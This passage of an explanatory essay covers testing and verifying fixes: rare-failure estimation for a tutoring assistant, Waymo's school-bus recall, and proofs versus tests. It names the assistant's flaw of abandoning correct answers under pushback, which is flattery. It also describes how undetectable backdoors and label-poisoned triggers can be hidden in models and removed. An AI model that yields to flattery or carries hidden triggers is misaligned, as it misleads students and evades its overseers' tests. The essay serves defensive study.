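P(at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above t) = 1 − (share of prompts with a failure rate of t or less)ⁿ

If 99.9% of disputes have a failure rate of 10% or less, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new disputes exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions were accurate, but probably rewrites of the same request fell on both sides of the random split, which makes prediction easier than for new requests. The earlier *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also predicted behaviours that never appeared in its evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, but it measured the probability of specific harmful outputs rather than of harmful replies in general.

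Two newer methods relax some of these requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. The program pauses generation at intervals, groups similar unfinished replies, and makes extra copies of those in groups with few replies. Suppose one of 100 unfinished replies has started to agree with the student. The program replaces it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 1/5,000, and continues them separately. If five end by abandoning the right answer, they add 5/5,000, or 0.1%, to the estimate. The estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies, and testers who later change their definition of a failure can reuse the same samples. The main version still needs access to the model's activations, which guide the grouping.

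*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as very long replies, using only the model's outputs. The method generates random prompts, searches in stages for increasingly extreme behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If 10% of prompts pass the first stage, 10% of those pass the second, and 20% of those reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

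To estimate a rate for schools, the tutoring assistant's developers would have to apply one of the first two methods to disputes drawn at random from real lessons and average the results. Suppose they do this for 200 disputes, and the assistant's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 in 199 of them and 20% in the other. The average is then about 0.1%. Without that one dispute, it would have been about 100 times lower, however precisely they had measured the rest.

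## Following a fix into use: Waymo's school-bus updates

The accuracy of estimates made before release depends on how closely the tests match real use, so developers need to keep measuring a fix after they release it. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, updated its cars in November 2025 because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Public records show much of what happened before and after the update.

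### From the first reports to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while students were getting off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

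The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its own bus cameras. None of its drivers had reported a problem with Waymo, but the video showed repeated violations (Fox 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The filing doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran on the August release, but tests of the old feature or the new prediction method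 alone could easily have missed a fault that occurred only when the two were used together.

Also on 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

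Waymo told the Austin school district (Austin ISD) in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

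On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally reported the defect and its remedy, an update that every car had already received. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district complains of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall", which suggests two changes to the cars, although there was only one.

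### Violations after the update

The cars continued to pass school buses after the rollout ended. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports a violation on 1 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying software was updated* describes another on 19 December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, lists two more, on 12 and 14 January, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

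Published totals of the violations differ. School Transportation News reports 24 in Austin by mid-January, while *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 at the end of that month. By March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). For Atlanta, Blad reports nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts before the August release. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports six.

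In its recall report, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 violations in the district's letter are not among them. Some may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about, and others may have had a different cause. A district official told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop before reaching the bus, which doesn't fit Waymo's description of cars that stop or slow down and then drive on.

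Whether those cases count against the update depends on its scope. A narrow scope would cover only cars that wait for a school bus and then drive on because their software classifies them as being in the way. A car that never detected the stop arm would fall outside that scope, but it would be a counterexample to the broader rule the district had asked for, that cars never pass a stopped school bus.

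### Finding the cause of each later failure

A violation after the update could have several causes, and they lead to different conclusions about the fix.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The car had not received the update | Its software version at the time | The failure is no evidence about the update |
| The original fault remains in some situations | Logs show that the car moved to avoid blocking the bus | The fix under-generalises |
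| The software has another fault | Logs show, for example, that the car missed the signals | The developers need a further fix |
| A person gave the car wrong information | A record of the exchange | Staff procedures, or the car's reliance on them, must change |
| The update created a new fault | The failure recurs in simulation with the new version but not the old one | The developers must revise or withdraw the update |

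The five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November may belong in the first row. The rollout had only begun that day and took 12 more days, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software. The district had good reason to expect better after the letter, but these five violations don't show that the update failed. The violations from 1 December onwards are stronger evidence of failure because every car had the update by then.

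The NTSB's account of an incident on 12 January shows why even a violation after full deployment needs investigating. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Several other drivers went past. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, an employee who helps when the software is unsure. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

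School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the NTSB's report is preliminary and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. Still, the agent's answer was clearly wrong. The car had been waiting while four vehicles passed, so nothing in the account suggests that the fault described in the recall had returned. The service as a whole still failed, and Waymo would need to explain why the car's system was uncertain about a bus with its signals on and why one wrong answer was enough to make the car pass it. The agent's mistake also can't explain the violation two days later, for which the report gives no cause, or those in December.

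### Did the update help?

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". When it announced the recall, it said the update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, disagreed. He told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

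Pickford's comparison is unfair to Waymo because one human driver may meet few stopped school buses in a year, while Waymo's cars share the same software and meet thousands a week across the country, according to the company. A fleet could therefore get repeated tickets even if its cars passed a smaller share of stopped buses than human drivers do. Waymo prefers to cite its claim that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers, but this doesn't measure how often they stop for school buses.

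The district's counts fit either view. The district's letter reports an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. Five more in the next eight weeks would be about 0.6 a week, or one per school week if schools were closed for three of those weeks. With so few violations, chance could explain a difference of this size.

Settling the dispute would require the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, as well as the number of violations. Suppose the cars met 6,000 stopped buses before the update and illegally passed 12 of them, or 1 in 500, then passed five after the update. If they met 10,000 stopped buses after the update, the rate fell by three-quarters, to 1 in 2,000, but if they met only 2,500, it didn't change. A fair comparison would also use the same cities and similar traffic, and exclude violations by cars without the update. To check Waymo's claim about human drivers,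 the district would need to know how often those drivers stopped for its buses. Its cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but that total doesn't show how often drivers stopped.

NHTSA asked for most of the missing data on 3 December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software version was running in each incident, and when the car had sent a request for remote assistance. It also asked whether Waymo had taken any car off the road afterwards, and why.

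### The investigations in November 2026

NHTSA has since closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential in the public filing.

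The Austin violations alone can't account for that majority, since the district had already recorded 19 of its 25 by 20 November. NHTSA must have counted other incidents, perhaps ones that Waymo reported. The majority shows that the update left a significant problem, but the rate of incidents could still have fallen. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three.

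The Straits Times reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. If later updates contributed to the improvement, the months without citations also don't show that the November update was enough.

The NTSB's investigation, which began on 23 January 2026, is still open. CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, so it may end in early 2027. The board can recommend changes but can't enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*.

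### Testing with real school buses

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and parking lot for more tests. It supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. The session lasted four hours, according to School Transportation News. Waymo described it as a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

This was a sensible way to widen the conditions, because a car that recognises one maker's lights may be less reliable with another's. But the fault described in the recall report was a decision to move, so better recognition of lights would address a different possible cause. A parking lot also lacks many of the conditions present on the road, such as the side street in Atlanta or the drivers who passed the waiting car in January. Waymo could vary those conditions in simulation or on a closed track.

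The district's transportation director said that two or three more violations followed the session. The data collected there could not affect how the cars drove until developers used it in an update, so these violations don't show that the session was useless. Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned.

### A procedure for releasing a fix

A staged release is safer than updating every system at once, and it also works as an experiment. Suppose Waymo had updated a randomly chosen half of its cars first, then waited until each half had met 3,000 stopped buses. At the old rate of one violation per 500 stopped buses, it would expect six from the cars still waiting. If the update had made no real difference, the chance of seeing no violations from the updated cars would be about 0.25%. Both halves would have faced the same weather, traffic and school holidays. However,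 half of the cars would keep a dangerous fault for longer, so the comparison should be short. Waymo should also have told the district when the last car in Austin would receive the update, instead of saying on the first day of the rollout that updates were in place.

The developers should count exposures, meaning every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those where the car behaved correctly. They also need more than one way to detect failures, since Austin's bus drivers had reported none. Suppose Waymo's logs reveal 20 violations in a city and bus cameras reveal 10, with eight appearing in both. The cameras found eight of the 20 in the logs, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all violations, the total is about 25. The two sources together found 22, so about three violations probably escaped both. The estimate is too low if the same violations are easy for both to detect.

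The acceptance rule should state what would lead to the system being withdrawn or restricted. If 1 violation in 2,000 encounters is acceptable, Waymo could restrict its cars after four violations in the first 2,000 encounters. A system with exactly the acceptable rate would reach four by chance only about 2% of the time. A separate rule could require an immediate restriction after any violation with a child in the road.

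A company can withdraw a system from some conditions without stopping the whole service. According to NHTSA notices, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones, and it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fault involving flooded roads. For the school-bus fault, it could have kept its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the start and end of the school day. Going back to the software it used before the August release might also have removed the fault, but Waymo would have lost the other changes in that release and would have had to test the older version again.

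Each confirmed failure should go into the test set, along with variants. From the 12 January incident, Waymo could build a test in which the remote agent gives the wrong answer and the car must stay where it is. The set also needs cases where the car should still move, such as when the feature for avoiding priority vehicles rightly moves it out of an ambulance's way. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026, though nothing connects that event with the school-bus update.

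Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a change to how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so developers shouldn't retest only after updates meant to affect the fixed behaviour. The tutoring assistant's developers should rerun their whole set of disputes and protected exceptions after any update, even one meant only to make replies shorter. If a school reports that the assistant has abandoned a correct answer, the developers should check which version it was using and whether the school had changed the system prompt before blaming the fix.

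## What testing cannot rule out and what proofs add

Counting failures can show how often a fix fails, but not that it never will. If the tutoring assistant's developers claim that it never gives up a correct answer in any dispute within the scope, one valid counterexample refutes them. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove the claim, because the next dispute may be an exception. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in "Notes on Structured Programming" (1972) that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

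Passing tests can support a claim about the failure rate. If a system handles 300 disputes drawn at random from real lessons without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such disputes below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million disputes.

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed some in the essay where he made it. If a program has a limited set of possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A program that unlocks a door for a visitor with a card and a code has to handle only four kinds of visitor, so four tests prove it correct. But a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁵⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. It may even fail on a message it passed before, because its replies are partly random.

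### Two systems that pass the same tests

A small example shows how two systems can agree on every test and differ elsewhere. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = x, and a faulty one is:

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For any finite list of tests, some faulty function passes them all. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = x and the faulty one is g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both return 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, but for 4, f returns 4 and g returns 10. Adding 4 to the tests exposes g, but multiplying the product in g by (x − 4) gives another faulty function, which passes all four tests and returns 29 for the input 5.

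Hidden tests make such a coincidence less likely, but they don't exclude it. A second tutoring assistant might behave exactly like the first unless the student mentions one particular six-digit worksheet number. A tester who tries 10,000 different numbers at random has a 1% chance of finding it. In an ordinary program, someone could find the exception by reading the code. A neural network has no line of code for the exception, but a tester might still hope to find some trace of it in the network's parameters.

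### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A classifier can pass its tests and still contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in it, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as the company promised.

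A backdoor is undetectable, in their definition, if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Roughly:

P(test flags a backdoored classifier) − P(test flags an honest classifier) ≈ 0

If a test flagged 40% of backdoored classifiers, it would also flag about 40% of honest ones, so the bank would learn nothing from the result.

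Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient search can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The second result is stronger because the tester can also inspect the training data and every parameter, but they proved it only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as cryptographers and computer scientists believe. In this case, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers.

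These results require a trainer who deliberately hides the mechanism, so they don't show that ordinary faults, which nobody is hiding, are undetectable. The inputs that trigger the backdoor must also be extremely rare in normal use, or a drop in accuracy would reveal it. An ordinary fault that affects 1 dispute in 100 would probably appear in a random sample of 300 disputes. The definition of undetectability compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one, which may have many faults of its own, and the theorems don't limit how easily a tester can find those.

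How a fault enters the model also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through the training data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. Suppose an attacker uses 2,000 labelled dialogues to teach the assistant to give way under a secret condition. A defender with 2,000 similar dialogues, labelled by whether they meet the condition, could run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the condition. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

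In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples that trigger the behaviour, so it applies only to working out the condition after failures have come to light and doesn't help anyone find the first one. For an accidental fault, such as the one triggered by a worksheet header, the proof suggests that developers with enough examples of both failures and successes could learn what distinguishes them.

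### Removing a fault without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, which it compares to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The approach builds on an older method for correcting programs that are right on most inputs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and it gives a wrong answer for 30 + 45. To work around the error, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 30 + 58, which is 88. Next, the user asks for 45 − 58, which is −13, or 87 modulo 100. The user then asks for 88 + 87 and gets 75, the correct answer to 30 + 45. The fault in 30 + 45 has no effect because the program never receives that sum.

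If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is very likely to be right after enough repeats, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from several others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Because the method relies on the structure of the task, the model can be malicious as long as it is accurate on average. Nobody knows a similar rule for turning a dispute about Magna Carta into random other disputes whose correct replies would combine into the correct reply to the original. The researchers describe their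 results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help real systems.

Simply training the model a little more is less dependable. The 2022 paper shows that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive such training.

### Proving a repair over a whole region

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs if someone can describe them mathematically. The algorithm in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) takes a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. It finds the smallest change to one layer of the network that makes the condition hold throughout the region, or proves that no change to that layer can.

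One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, x, and one output. The output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the network's graph consists of straight segments joined at corners. In this range the only corner is at x = 1. A straight segment stays within the limits if both its ends do, so checking the output at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough.

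Changing one particular weight by Δ gives an output of −0.5 − 0.5Δ at x = 0.5 and −1 − Δ at x = 1. The first must be at most −0.4, so Δ must be at least −0.2. The second must be at least −0.8, so Δ must be at most −0.2. The repair is therefore Δ = −0.2, which also works at 1.5.

| x | Output before | Output after | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | Yes |
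| 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | No |

Changing a weight can move the corners, which makes the calculation much harder. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines where the corners are, while the other has the changed weights and produces the output. The search for a repair then becomes a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

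The proof doesn't cover the output at x = 2, which changed from −1.0 to −0.6 (last row of the table) although the specification didn't require it to. If −1.0 was correct, the repair has damaged a protected exception. Choosing the smallest change to the weights makes such damage less likely but doesn't prevent it. To protect the exception, the developers would have to add it to the specification and run the algorithm again.

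The method's computing time depends mainly on the number of straight pieces. For a region with n dimensions and a network with m units, this number typically grows in proportion to mⁿ, and in the worst case exponentially. With 1,000 units, there are roughly 1,000 pieces along a line, a million across a flat surface and a billion in three dimensions. The method therefore suits regions with few dimensions, such as a line of images that runs from a clear photograph to a foggy one. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents another method for repairing ReLU networks and reports fewer side effects than earlier methods.

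### Certifying that small changes don't matter

Randomised smoothing offers a different guarantee, that no small change to a particular input will alter the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common class. If one class wins by a wide margin, a slightly altered image must produce the same winner. The size of the safe change is:

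R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies assigned to the winning class, and p_B is an upper limit on the share assigned to any other class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. To measure an alteration, the tester squares the change in each pixel value, adds these squares and takes the square root of the sum. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.64, or many pixels by much less, without changing the prediction.

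The proof uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be of any size or design. But the tester has to estimate p_A from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 got 67% of the images right, and 49% were both right and certified at that radius. At a radius of 3, the best result was 12% both right and certified.

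A certificate shows that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong, so smoothing doesn't reliably stop backdoors. As Goldwasser and colleagues explain, someone who controls the model can make it wrong on the chosen input and everything nearby, and the model will then give the same wrong answer on the noisy copies.

### Why the tutor's rule is hard to specify

These methods were far from covering a chatbot's open-ended replies. One of the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted to repair has 727,626 parameters, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 11,000 times as many. In 2025 and 2026, researchers still judged language-model fixes such as AlphaSteer and GLIME by testing them rather than proving that they worked throughout a region.

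Someone would still have to write the specification even if computers were faster. "The assistant concedes when the student is right" is clear to a teacher, but a proof needs an exact set of inputs and an exact condition on the outputs. The set of dialogues in which the student is right is hard to define exactly, because replacing 170 with 180 in one message can reverse the correct response, while rewriting the whole message may leave it unchanged. A program can check who is right about a multiplication, but not whether a student's evidence would give a competent teacher reason to reconsider a historical date. Conceding is also hard to define, because the assistant can do it in many different words.

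The developers could prove something much narrower. They could fix the wording of the dispute, require the assistant to put its final answer in a separate box, and make it always choose the most likely next token. If they use products of two whole numbers from 1 to 20 and let the student propose any wrong whole number from 1 to 400, there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 possible disputes, and they could run them all. They could then swap the two answers, so that the student is right, and run another 159,600. If the assistant passed every test, they would have proved that it handles these disputes correctly with that wording and those settings. The proof would not cover any other wording, even if the student only added "please".

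### Looking for removal inside the model

When a model stops showing a behaviour, training may have removed whatever caused it or only suppressed it, and we can't always tell which from the model's outputs. For example, if a network's last layer adds two internal numbers, it gives the same output for 3 and 1 as for 4 and 0. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input while differing inside.

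In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) looked for such differences in image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class. In their main experiment, they trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then tried to remove the airplane class with each of seven unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained ten new networks without any airplane pictures, so these had never learned the class.

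They used several internal measures. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's internal numbers, using labelled pictures that included airplanes. Another, CKA, compares how two networks arrange the same pictures internally and equals 1 when the arrangements match. They also retrained some of the networks on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs (passes through this data) needed to recognise 90% of new airplanes.

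| Network | Airplanes recognised | Airplanes recognised by the probe | CKA with retrained networks | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | Never (0 of 3 runs) |

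All three unlearning methods in the table look perfect in the first column, and all three networks still classified at least 97% of the other pictures correctly. The comparison with the retrained network is necessary because the probe scored 45.1% even there. That network had never seen an airplane, so the probe must have learned to recognise airplanes from its own training. A tester who used only the raw score would mistake some of this new learning for old knowledge, as with the probes that put answers into unlearned language models.

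For SSD, the evidence favours suppression. Its network scored far higher than the retrained network when probed for airplanes, and it relearned the class sooner while keeping more of its accuracy on other pictures. The results for the other two are harder to interpret. SCRUB is close to the retrained network on the probe but not by CKA, and by the time it had relearned airplanes, it got every other class wrong. Amnesiac scored highest of the three on the probe but never relearned the class. Its CKA of 0.09 shows that it differs greatly from a retrained network, but that difference could come from damage rather than hidden knowledge.

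Yong and colleagues call a network inconsistent with retraining if its measurements fall outside the range for the ten retrained networks, but they don't treat a result inside the range as proof of removal. Their experiments cover only image classifiers and the removal of whole classes. Training the ten comparison networks for the main experiment took about one hour on one graphics processor, but retraining a large language model from scratch even once may be too expensive.

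The method also requires developers to know which training data caused the behaviour. Nobody can list every text that taught a language model to defer to people. But if the tutoring assistant's fault came from a known set of fine-tuning dialogues, the developers could return to the base model, repeat the fine-tuning without those dialogues and use the result for comparison. They would still need to interpret any remaining trace with care, because the assistant must still be able to concede when the student is right.
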